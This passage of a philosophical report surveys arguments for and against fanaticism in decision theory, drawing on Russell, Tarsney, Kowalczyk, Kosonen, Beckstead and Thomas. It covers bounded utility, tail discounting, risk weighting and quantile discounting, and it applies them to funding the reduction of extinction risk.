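Both arguments survive in a weaker form. Separability is consistent with stochastic dominance if it is restricted to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This restricted version still implies fanaticism if we add what Russell calls Compensation, the assumption that a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby. Russell also replaces Negative Reflection with the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two prospects are equally good supposing some event doesn't happen, their overall ranking should match their ranking supposing it does. Together with Background Independence and a few other assumptions, the principle implies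 fanaticism about gains or about losses.

Russell objects that the reasons for believing the restricted principles seem to support the general ones too. If separability appeals to us because unaffected galaxies shouldn't matter, it is hard to see why they should matter when a lottery has infinitely many possible results. He also shows that a non-fanatic can keep separability in full by giving up Compensation instead. On one such view, near and distant parts of the universe each contribute a limited amount of value. A galaxy can then be so good that no further improvement to it would make up for a large loss elsewhere.

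Russell considers every consistent view strange and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His results imply that non-fanatics face a strange dependence on remote lives, but also that fanatics can't claim to avoid it.

### The argument from individuals' prospects

Tarsney finds a third argument the most compelling of those he discusses, though he rejects it. It begins with the idea that individuals are what matter, so we should compare prospects by what each person stands to gain or lose. Its main premise, Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same probability of each kind of life, including no life at all.

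The proof needs three other premises. The first is transitivity. The second, Positive Additions, is that adding enough people with good enough lives can always make a worse outcome better than any given alternative. The third, Superdominance, is that one prospect is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the other.

Suppose outcome G is better than outcome B by 1,000 good lives. We want a prize so large that a 25% chance of it, with B otherwise, is better than getting G for certain. On the total view, adding 1,001 good lives to B makes it better than G. Now suppose there are four groups of 1,001 possible people and four equally likely states. The table shows who exists in addition to the people in B.

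| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | group 1 | group 2 | group 3 | group 4 |
| Concentrated | all four groups | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The proof then takes three steps:

1. Spread adds 1,001 good lives to B in every state, so each of its outcomes is better than G. By Superdominance, Spread is better than G for certain.
2. Every possible person has a 25% chance of a good life under Spread and a 25% chance of the same life under Concentrated. By Anteriority, the two prospects are equally good.
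3. By transitivity, Concentrated is better than G for certain. But Concentrated is just a 25% chance of 4,004 extra lives, with B otherwise.

With a billion groups and a billion states, the same steps show that a one-in-a-billion chance of 1.001 × 10¹² extra lives is better than 1,000 extra lives for certain. These steps work for any probability above zero, so they establish fanaticism.

The proof never requires anyone to judge whether a larger prize makes up for a lower probability. It also doesn't depend on the total view. Someone who thinks that each additional person adds less value than the last can still accept Positive Additions, although they may need much larger groups. Those who reject the premise include people who think that populations of different sizes are never comparable in value and people who think that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering.

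### Two replies to Anteriority

Tarsney first replies that the premises contradict one another once prospects can have infinitely many outcomes. This version also uses a mirror image of Positive Additions, on which adding enough bad lives can make any outcome worse than any given alternative. Suppose a good life counts as +1, a bad life counts as −1, and there are infinitely many states, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table shows the first three states of a prospect that adds larger and larger groups to some starting population.

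| | State 1 (1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (one person) | good | bad | bad |
| Group 2 (two people) | absent | good | bad |
| Group 3 (four people) | absent | absent | good |
| Total change in value | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each new group is just large enough to outweigh the suffering of the earlier ones, so the change is always +1. Swapping every good life with every bad one gives a second prospect, in which the change is always −1. The first prospect is certain to improve the world and the second is certain to make it worse, so by Superdominance the first is better. But the person in group 1 has a 50% chance of a good life and a 50% chance of a bad one under both prospects. The people in group 2 have a 25% chance of each, and the later groups follow the same pattern, so by Anteriority the prospects are equally good.

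A fanatic can restrict Anteriority or Superdominance to prospects with finitely many outcomes, since the proof of fanaticism uses only those. Tarsney accepts that this restores consistency but, like Russell, doubts that the restricted principle keeps its appeal. If comparing prospects person by person is the right method, it should also work for prospects with infinitely many outcomes. He thinks the method is mistaken because it requires a privileged way of identifying people in one possible world with people in another, and he doubts that any such matching matters morally. He doesn't expect everyone to share this doubt.

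His second reply doesn't involve infinity. In a case called Great Escape, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one spacecraft that might carry a few people to another star. There are two possible designs, and which one works depends on which of two equally likely theories of physics is true. Under Theory 1, the universe is also vast and almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while under Theory 2 it is small and humanity is probably alone.

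| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | humanity survives, and so do others | no intelligent life remains |
| Design 2 | humanity dies out, but others live on | humanity survives |

Both designs give every individual the same chances, so Anteriority ranks them equally. Tarsney thinks it entirely reasonable to prefer Design 2, and even to pay a small extra tax for it, because it almost guarantees that intelligent life will continue somewhere. If he is right, we can reasonably care about how people's fates are correlated as well as about each person's chances. Spread and Concentrated also differ only in this correlation. Spread guarantees that some group will exist, whereas Concentrated creates everyone or no one.

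Someone who maximises expected value on the total view will be indifferent between the designs, because each has the same expected number of lives. Great Escape gives her no reason to change her mind. But the argument from Anteriority was supposed to convince people who don't already maximise expected value, and many of them will share Tarsney's preference.

### Rescuing people who already exist

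In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk avoids questions about who might come into existence by considering people who are already in danger. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A captain has time to try only one island, and can certainly reach the small one but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one.

Suppose the captain has lost the address book and doesn't know who is on which island. Each of the five people then has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island, so going there gives each a 3/15 chance of rescue. Going to the large island gives each a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15. Everyone is more likely to survive if the captain heads for the large island, so that seems better. Finding the address book would reveal who is where, but it shouldn't matter who is saved, and the numbers haven't changed. Kowalczyk concludes that the large island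 is still the better choice.

Suppose there are *n* people on the small island and *m* on the large one, and the captain has a probability *p* of reaching the large one. Heading for the large island is better whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*. If *n* is 1,000 and *p* is one in a billion, *m* must be more than 10¹². This view is fanaticism about rescues, and it concerns which option is better rather than what the captain has a duty to do.

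The argument can appeal to people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives, because each person is comparing a higher chance of survival with a lower one, not weighing a small chance against a large prize. It also doesn't require the captain to be neutral about risk. But a captain who cares about ensuring that at least one person survives can reject the principle that a rescue is better whenever it gives everyone a greater chance of survival. She would then have to overrule all five people in the version without an address book, even though each of them would be safer if she went to the large island.

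Kowalczyk's premises also contradict one another when infinitely many people might be in danger. He suggests that "better" may have no settled meaning in such cases, much as the ordinary meaning of "more numerous" doesn't settle whether there are more whole numbers than square numbers. There may be no fact about which premise to restrict, but he argues that fanaticism is true whichever we choose. He thinks people can still reasonably doubt particular fanatical conclusions, because a tiny error in an estimated probability can reverse the ranking of the options.

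### What each kind of opponent gives up

Someone who applies a bounded utility function to the total value of the world denies Non-Timidity, Background Independence and Anteriority. She can keep transitivity, stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, so she avoids the predictable change of mind in the Indology case. If she instead limits the value of each part of the universe separately, she can keep Background Independence and even full separability, but she must give up Compensation.

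People who ignore sufficiently small probabilities also deny Non-Timidity, because at some point a slight fall in a prize's probability takes it below their threshold. They can rank large and small versions of the same choice in the same way, but they violate the Sure Thing Principle. To resist Kowalczyk's argument, they have to ignore a possibility when deciding what is best overall, even though no individual islander would ignore it.

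Denying transitivity blocks the spectrum argument, the proof from Anteriority and the rescue argument. Someone who denies it can accept every trade in the rescuer's chain, but she is no longer guaranteed to have an option that is at least as good as all the others.

Tarsney keeps transitivity and stochastic dominance but rejects Anteriority. As a permissivist, he can accept that making all 2,062 trades is rationally permissible, and only has to deny that it is rationally required.

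## Arguments against fanaticism, and rules that avoid it

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it implies that we should give up a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-a-googol chance of something sufficiently better. The spectrum argument weakens that objection by showing that the alternatives have strange consequences too. Critics have therefore looked for arguments that don't depend on our reaction to a single case.

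A common defence of maximising expected value is that it pays off in the long run. Someone who keeps taking favourable bets will probably come out ahead, because her average winnings tend towards the expected value of a single bet. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that this argument fails when the chance of winning is small enough. In Kosonen's dialogue, Satan offers to toss a biased coin for Pascal every fifty years for a billion years. If the coin lands heads, Satan creates a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is a one followed by a googol zeros). Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for the next fifty years. The chance that any of the 20 million tosses lands heads is one in a googolplex.

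Pascal maximises expected value by accepting every time, but he is almost certain to get a billion years of torture and nothing else. In this case, refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, so the long-run defence does not support fanaticism.

### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a version of the St Petersburg game in 1713, and his cousin Daniel published a simpler version in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2ⁿ if this takes *n* tosses. The expected prize is

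(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum grows without limit. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though half of all games pay only $2 and only one in 1,024 pays more than $1,024. Nicolaus remarked that no sensible person would give even 20 coins.

Daniel's solution was that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Suppose utility rises by one unit each time the prize doubles, so that $2 is worth 1, $4 is worth 2 and $8 is worth 3. The game's expected utility is then (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + …, which adds up to 2, the same as $4 for certain.

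The mathematician Karl Menger saw that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the game pays $4, $16, $256 and so on, squaring the prize each time, the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and the sum is infinite again. This can happen with any utility function that has no upper limit. Kosonen notes that we can also replace money with something that may not lose value as it accumulates, such as days of life. Russell's lottery W was the St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes.

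### A gamble better than all its prizes

Tarsney shows that fanaticism leads to the same trouble as an infinite sum, even for people who don't calculate expectations.

Suppose the first prize is saving two lives. If fanaticism is true, there is a second prize so good that a 1/4 chance of it, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting the first prize for certain. There is a third prize so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on without end. The table gives prizes that would be large enough for someone who maximises expected lives saved.

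| Toss on which the coin first lands heads | Probability | Lives saved | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2,000 | 125 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 100,000 | 3,125 |

From the second row on, the figure in the last column is greater than the number of lives in the row above.

The whole gamble is better than a 1/4 chance of saving ten lives and otherwise none, because it has the same chance of saving ten and also saves someone in every other case. That 1/4 chance was already better than saving two lives for certain, so the whole gamble is too. The same reasoning shows that the gamble is better than saving ten lives for certain, or 100, or any other number on the list. A fanatic therefore prefers the gamble to every outcome it could have, and will be disappointed by whichever one she gets.

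Besides fanaticism, this argument needs only transitivity and stochastic dominance. A fanatic can't escape it by giving up expected utility theory.

### The blue coin and the green coin

A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent's preferences lead her to a result that is certainly worse than one she could have had. Tarsney's money pump for fanatics uses three gambles, shown here with prizes from the same list.

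| | Heads on toss 1 | Heads on toss 2 | Heads on toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Lower Blue | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Higher Blue | 100 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

A blue coin decides the result of both blue gambles, and a separate green coin decides the result of Green. The fanatic first chooses between Lower Blue and Higher Blue. If she chooses Higher Blue, she sees how the blue coin lands and can then exchange her prize for Green, whose coin nobody has tossed yet. She reasons as follows:

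1. If she chooses Higher Blue and wins 100 lives, she will exchange them for Green, because she prefers Green to each of its possible prizes and 100 lives is one of them. The same is true if she wins 2,000 lives, or 100,000, or any larger prize on the list.
2. She can predict this now, so choosing Higher Blue really means ending up with Green.
3. Lower Blue has the same probabilities as Green but better prizes, so she chooses Lower Blue.

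However the blue coin lands, she would have saved more lives by choosing Higher Blue and keeping her prize. She knew this from the start, and her preferences still required her to do something else. (Russell found the same change of mind in fanatics who know that they will regret a gamble whatever its result.)

The fanatic could decide in advance to take Higher Blue and keep the prize, then follow her plan even when she would rather have Green. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Tarsney doubts that past decisions have this kind of authority. A plan can help people resist temptation, but the fanatic's later preference for Green follows from the same principles as her plan, not from a moment of weakness.

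The fanatic's best reply is to accept that she will do worse and deny that this makes her irrational. The money pump requires infinitely many possible prizes. If the coin could be tossed at most a hundred times, Green would have a best prize, she would never exchange that prize for Green, and the argument would fail. With infinitely many prizes, she would need to control what she does at infinitely many later points, which she cannot do. She can call that an unfortunate situation rather than a fault in her preferences. Tarsney says he would be open to this reply if he found the arguments for fanaticism convincing, but he still thinks the money pump counts heavily against fanaticism.

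This reply has a drawback for the fanatic. She asks us to overlook a failure because it occurs only in infinite cases, and she has to ask us to do the same for the principles behind the arguments in her favour, such as separability and Anteriority.

Beckstead and Thomas raise another problem for fanatics who think that infinitely good outcomes are possible. On their view, a one-in-a-googol chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any given finite good. An infinite prize is better still, so a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value is better than every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this "infinity-obsessed", though they say it is unclear how much difference this would make in ordinary situations.

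They also argue that if we handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, someone with any confidence in a fanatical theory must act like a fanatic.

### Limiting utility

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism within expected utility theory is to cap utility. No gamble can then be better than each of its prizes, because an average can't be higher than every value being averaged.

To compare this rule with others, suppose someone can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but the bounded function from earlier, *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000), ranks the certain option higher, and would do so however many lives the gamble could save at those odds.

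Expected utility theorists have a reason to accept a limit on utility even if they don't mind fanaticism. Their standard axiom of Continuity implies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than Y. A gamble with infinite expected utility violates this axiom, because even a one-in-a-googol chance of playing it has infinite expected utility. Kosonen shows that the standard axioms require utility to have limits.

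An upper limit makes choices depend on scale and on remote lives, as we saw. It also causes problems near the limit, even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to the limit, and offer her two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ happy years | one hour of misery |
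| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ happy years | two hours of misery |

She chooses the first gamble. The extra years in the second add almost no utility, so an even chance of avoiding one hour of misery matters more to her.

A lower limit on utility has a mirror-image implication that is harder to accept. Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year if the coin lands heads, and one person has one enjoyable day if it lands tails. In the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has two enjoyable days on tails. Suppose also that the world is otherwise neither very good nor very bad, and that a year of suffering for 10¹⁰ people would bring it extremely close to the lower limit. The agent then chooses the second gamble, because the additional suffering lowers utility by less than one person's extra enjoyable day raises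 it.

Kosonen identifies another problem for people who think that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. If they also accept limited utility, they must sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. The simplest version sets a threshold, such as one in a million, and ignores every outcome less probable than that. It therefore ignores the one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives and selects the safe bet.

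Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that ignoring small enough risks also helps moral theories that contain absolute duties. An absolute duty not to kill innocent people might seem to forbid driving, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. If drivers can ignore a small enough risk, they can drive without breaching the duty.

In its simplest form, though, the rule's result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a rescuer can save either exactly 1,000 people or some number from 1,001 to 2,000, with each number equally likely. The second option is certain to save more people. But each of its thousand possible outcomes has a probability of 0.1%, so we ignore all of them under the rule.

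Applying the threshold to states of the world instead of outcomes doesn't help. We can divide "it will rain tomorrow" into a trillion states by the exact number of drops that fall, and each will be extremely improbable.

Yoaav Isaacs and others make the related objection that the rule gives no weight to some improvements that have no drawbacks. Suppose two vaccines have the same cost and the same ordinary effects, but the second also has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the disease for ever. The second is obviously better, yet the rule ranks them equally.

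Defenders can refine the threshold by ignoring only outcomes far less probable than the most probable one, or by discarding the least probable outcomes until their combined probability reaches some small limit. Tarsney notes that these versions' answers still change when a trivial difference splits one probable outcome into many improbable ones.

### Ignoring the extremes

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst possibilities of each prospect instead of its least probable ones. With a threshold of one in a million, the rule sets aside any outcome so good that the chance of doing at least as well is one in a million or less, and treats the worst outcomes the same way. It then compares the expected values of what remains, and uses the extremes only to break ties.

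In the case of the two rescues, a 1% threshold removes the ten best and ten worst results of the second option. The remaining results still average about 1,500 lives, so the rule gives the right answer. It also selects the better vaccine, because the chance of ending the disease breaks the tie. It ranks saving 1,000 lives for certain above a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵, because the threshold removes that outcome entirely.

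The rule still has the threshold problem that Wilkinson raised, and it also permits some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is better than any finite good, and that gamble hardly seems more sensible than one with a 0.00001 chance.

Tail discounting also makes people reverse their choices as events unfold. Suppose the threshold is again one in a million, and a donor is comparing two rescue plans:

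- The small plan saves 1,000 people for certain.
- The large plan has a 10% chance of saving a million people.

She prefers the large plan, which saves 100,000 people in expectation. Now suppose either plan will go ahead only if a storm occurs, which has a one-in-200,000 chance. The large plan now has only a one-in-2,000,000 chance of saving anyone, so she ignores its benefit. The small plan has a one-in-200,000 chance, which is above her threshold, so she prefers it. If the storm comes, she will prefer the large plan again.

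Someone could therefore charge her a small fee to switch from the large plan to the small one before the storm, and another to switch back once it has started. She would end up with her original plan, having paid both fees. If she foresees this, she may be able to refuse the first exchange. Kosonen considers several policies that might protect her but still regards this money pump as a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

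The donor has violated Independence, another axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, if one prospect is better than another, a chance of the first is better than an equal chance of the second when everything else is the same.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory for people who care about more than the average result of a gamble. It changes how much weight probabilities get without setting any of them to zero.

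To score a prospect, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. For each better outcome, in ascending order, we add its extra utility over the previous one, multiplied by *r*(*q*), where *q* is the probability of doing at least that well. The function *r* represents the agent's attitude to risk and rises from 0 when *q* is 0 to 1 when *q* is 1. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the score is ordinary expected utility.

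Suppose instead that *r*(*q*) = *q*², and that utility is the number of lives saved. A 50% chance of saving 300 people then scores 0.5² × 300 = 75, so this agent would rather save 100 people for certain. In the test case, the long shot has a 10⁻⁹ chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives, which scores (10⁻⁹)² × 10¹⁵ = 10⁻³, or a thousandth of a life, so she chooses the safe bet there too.

But she is still a fanatic. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, the weight is smaller than the probability but still above zero, so a large enough prize, here more than 10²¹ lives, makes up for it. To avoid fanaticism, she would need to limit her utility function or make *r* so extreme that the theory becomes a form of tail discounting.

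Risk weighting can still affect the case for preventing extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has applied the theory to this question, and an example with invented numbers shows how risk weighting could reverse the usual conclusion. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and survival leads to one of three futures.

| Future if humanity survives | Value | Probability | Weight when *r*(*q*) = *q*² |
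|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | +100 | 10% | 1% |
| Unremarkable | 0 | 88% | 95.04% |
| Very bad | −100 | 2% | 3.96% |

The expected value of survival is 10 − 2 = 8, so an expected-value maximiser wants humanity to survive. The risk-weighted score is 1 − 3.96 = −2.96, which is worse than extinction. With these numbers, any reduction in the risk of extinction lowers the score, because it also makes the very bad future more likely. If there were no chance of a very bad future, risk weighting would make survival less valuable but could not make it worse than extinction.

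### Comparing prospects point by point

Tarsney describes another rule, quantile discounting, which fits the intuition against fanaticism more closely. If a prospect's possible outcomes are lined up from worst to best, with each taking up a share of the line equal to its probability, the outcome halfway along is the median and the one three-quarters of the way along is the 75th percentile. These positions are called quantiles.

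We can then compare two prospects to see which has the better outcome at each point. The rule prefers the safe bet if the long shot does better over only a tiny part of the line and the safe bet does better over a large enough part, no matter how much better the long shot does.

In the test case, the long shot is ahead only over the best billionth of the line, so the rule selects the safe bet. In the example from the start of this report, N saves 1,000 people for certain, and L lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. If the starting risk is 10%, N is ahead by 1,000 lives at almost every point. L is ahead only over a billionth of the line, near the 10% mark, where humanity has a long future under L but goes extinct under N. Quantile discounting therefore ranks N above L, however many people the future might contain.

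Many critics of fanaticism want this verdict, and quantile discounting gives it whatever the starting risk. But any rule that always gives this kind of verdict leads to a cycle.

### Why a sure improvement cannot always win

Suppose a rule always prefers some guaranteed improvement to a small enough shift in probability from one outcome to another. Let the improvement be saving 1,000 more lives, and suppose for now that a shift of 25 percentage points is small enough. The table shows how many lives each of five prospects saves in four equally likely states.

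| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| After trade 1 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| After trade 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| After trade 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| After trade 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The rule favours the first trade because of how it ranks two ways to improve a prospect that saves nobody in state 1 and 5,000 people in each of the other states. Saving 1,000 more people in every state would turn this prospect into the second row. Shifting a 25% probability from saving nobody to saving 5,000 would turn it into the first row. The rule ranks the sure improvement higher, so it ranks the second row above the first.

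For the second trade, the starting point is a prospect that saves 1,000 people in states 1 and 2 and 6,000 in states 3 and 4. Applying the sure improvement to it gives the third row, while shifting 25 percentage points of probability from 1,000 to 6,000 gives the second row. The rule therefore favours this trade too, and the same reasoning covers the last two trades.

By the last row, someone who follows the rule has gone from saving 5,000 people for certain to saving 4,000 for certain. She prefers each row to the one above it but must also prefer the first row to the last, so her preferences form a cycle.

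The same steps produce a cycle for any threshold above zero. Nobody would treat 25 percentage points as a tiny shift, but if the threshold is one in a billion, we can use a billion states and a billion trades, and start with a billion and one improvements in each state.

The proof assumes that every outcome could be at least slightly better and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain. It doesn't require value to be unlimited, or even measurable in numbers. Tarsney therefore thinks that someone who wants to keep the rule should accept the cycle rather than deny either assumption. He thinks the cycle's length makes it somewhat less troubling. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, every cycle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, and it would be very hard to lead anyone through so many trades. He still thinks the rule isn't worth keeping if it requires cyclic preferences.

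Tarsney compares the proof with Parfit's argument about distributing benefits. Suppose we think it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of people an extra minute each. Now imagine a million people and a million choices. In each choice, we can give a different person a year or give everyone a minute. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minute gives everyone a million minutes, or almost two years. Someone who resists Parfit's argument can choose other benefits and claim that the small ones never add up to the large one. Opponents of fanaticism can't make the same claim about probabilities, because enough shifts of one in a billion add up to certainty.

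An expected utility maximiser can avoid the cycle by assigning some outcomes the highest possible utility. For example, she might assign it to every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives. But beyond that point she would be indifferent to whether anyone else lived or died, which Tarsney finds implausible.

### Why option L can still win

Bounded utility in its usual form, where outcomes approach the limit without reaching it, doesn't produce cycles, and neither does tail discounting. The proof therefore implies that both must sometimes rank a tiny shift in probability above a large, certain improvement, and option L can be one of those cases.

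We start with bounded utility. Suppose that about 10¹¹ people will ever have lived if humanity goes extinct soon, and that survival would add another 10¹⁴. Let the utility of a world with *x* lives be *x* / (*x* + 10¹²). Extinction has a utility of about 0.09 and survival about 0.99. If the starting risk of extinction is 10%, the options add the following amounts of expected utility.

| Option | Added if humanity survives (90%) | Added if humanity goes extinct (10%) | Added in total |
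|---|---|---|---|
| N | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| L | – | – | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

L adds about eleven times as much as N. L's effect is one billionth of the gap between extinction and survival, which makes up most of the scale. N saves 1,000 people in either case, but the world has a 90% chance of already being close to the limit, where their lives add almost nothing.

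The starting risk affects this comparison here, although it made no difference for someone who maximises expected value. If the starting risk were 1% instead of 10%, N would add only about a tenth as much, while L would add the same amount. L's advantage therefore grows as the starting risk falls. But a function that flattened out much earlier could favour N, because extinction and survival would both be very close to the limit.

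Tail discounting also favours L if the starting risk of extinction is 10% and the rule ignores the best and worst 0.01% of possibilities. L changes the probabilities near the 10% mark, well within the range the rule counts, so it is worth about 100,000 lives to N's 1,000, as in the original calculation. Tarsney notes that in such cases tail discounting is exactly as fanatical as maximising expected value. If the starting risk were below 0.01%, the rule would ignore extinction and favour N.

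Donors who ignore improbable states might reject L whatever the starting risk, because the state in which their money prevents extinction has only a one-in-a-billion probability. But if a million donors funded separate projects like L, they could together lower the risk by about one in a thousand. If each donor ignores their own contribution because it is too small, they give up a benefit that they would not ignore if they chose as a group. Kosonen considers whether donors should instead look at what they can achieve together, but finds problems with that too.

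### Constrained permissivism

Tarsney concludes that the blue and green coins count against fanaticism, while the cycle counts against always preferring a sure improvement to a tiny shift in probability. Neither argument shows that everyone must be an anti-fanatic in the narrow sense. Even if fanatical preferences are irrational, that conclusion also requires Completeness, the principle that a rational person must either prefer one of two prospects or be indifferent between them. Tarsney rejects Completeness and allows people to have no settled preference.

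He calls the resulting view constrained permissivism. It allows people to maximise any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes, and to leave some comparisons between safe bets and long shots unsettled. It forbids fanaticism and any rule that always ranks a large enough sure improvement above a small enough shift in probability.

Tarsney uses the cycle to explain how people with unsettled preferences can avoid money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off. Suppose someone begins with only one preference among the five rows, for saving 5,000 people for certain over saving 4,000 for certain. Each time she makes a trade, she treats her choice as settling how she ranks those two rows. After three trades, she ranks her current row at least as high as the first one, and therefore above the last, so she refuses the fourth trade. She could also have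 refused an earlier trade.

She can also act very much like a fanatic, maximising expected value in almost every choice, even for extremely long shots. With the blue and green coins, she has to choose Higher Blue and must not plan to exchange every possible prize for Green. She doesn't have to decide in advance how large a prize must be before she keeps it.

Permissivism accommodates fanatical rankings more fully than anti-fanatical ones. A permissivist may rank any finite list of prospects exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. She can't always adopt the rankings of someone who puts sure improvements first, because those rankings can form a cycle in a list as short as the five rows above.

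Constrained permissivism has drawbacks too. Tarsney has to reject Anteriority, the idea that two prospects are equally good whenever they give everyone the same chances. His view also permits someone whose utility function has a high enough limit to risk utopia on a one-in-a-googol chance of something better, although many people think that no reasonable person would.

A donor who wants to know whether to fund N or L may find the view too lenient. Some bounded utility functions favour L and others favour N, and she may also have no settled preference between them. As far as these arguments go, she can reasonably choose either, unless her uncertainty about the rest of the world makes L stochastically dominate N.

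## Whether the case for reducing long-term risk needs fanaticism

The comparison between N and L has so far used two invented numbers, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction and 10¹⁴ future lives. A donor who rejects fanaticism will worry about the first number because it is so small. Whether she should worry depends on why it is small, and on whether L would still have a higher expected value than N if she left out the most improbable futures.

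### The risk, the collective effort and one donor's share

People who call preventing extinction a long shot could mean that a catastrophe is unlikely, that even a large collective effort would probably not prevent one, or that a single donation or career would almost certainly make no difference. Only the chance that one person makes the difference is clearly tiny.

Many estimates of the risk itself are high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) cites Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 19% chance of human extinction by the same date, the median estimate among participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. These are educated guesses, and others are lower. Tarsney has since used a 1% chance of extinction before 2100, the median forecast from a group with good records on shorter-range questions.

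To estimate what a collective effort could achieve, Tarsney asks how much humanity could improve its chance of surviving the next thousand years if it devoted all its labour to that goal. He considers one percentage point a very safe lower bound. He also cites Todd's estimate that $100 billion would be enough to lower extinction risk by one percentage point.

He then works out what $1 million would buy. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year provide 10¹⁶ hours of labour over a thousand years, and $1 million pays for about 20,000 of them. That is two trillionths of the total, so if every hour contributes equally, the grant raises the chance of survival by

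2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A forty-year career of 80,000 hours would contribute four times as much. Tarsney thinks this figure is far too pessimistic, since an early hour of work on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average hour. Dividing Todd's estimate evenly gives 10⁻⁷ for the same $1 million, five million times as much.

On Todd's figure, the donor may not need to consider the distant future. One ten-millionth of eight billion people is 800 lives, while Tarsney estimates that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements would save about 333. On Tarsney's lower bound, the same calculation gives less than a thousandth of a life, and only an enormous number of future lives could make up the difference.

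### Which probability matters

If 100,000 donors each gave $1 million, Todd's figure implies that they would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Few people would call a government fanatical for spending $100 billion on that. A defender of L can therefore say that the donor's probability is tiny only because we have divided a sensible project into 100,000 pieces.

An opponent can reply that the donor doesn't choose the whole project. Fanaticism is a thesis about how an agent must rank her own prospects, and the donor's prospects differ by a probability of one in ten million whatever the other donors do. If someone thinks such a small difference can never justify letting 333 people die, the fact that other people face the same choice will not change her mind.

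Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that if we consider the whole series of decisions that a choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us to maximise expected value throughout the series. To the extent that the series should guide each choice, we should then maximise expected value each time.

How much this helps L depends on whose decisions belong to the series. Suppose someone faces 1,000 separate choices between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If she always gambles, her chance of saving nobody is less than one in 20,000, and she will probably save about 10,000 people instead of 1,000. But if she chooses L 1,000 times, the chance that any of her donations prevents extinction is only one in a million. Her series is much too short to make success likely, so the argument has to include other people's decisions.

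Pooling everyone's decisions into one series can raise a small probability of success if it is small because each person does a small share of the work, but not if the whole project depends on an unlikely fact. In Dyson's Wager, the research is useless if the universe has the wrong structure, however many people donate. Similarly, Pascal's mugger is no more likely to be honest if a million more people pay him.

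L's one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction could easily be small for the harmless reason. But the value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would last afterwards, which may depend on the improbable facts.

### Surviving this century is not surviving for a billion years

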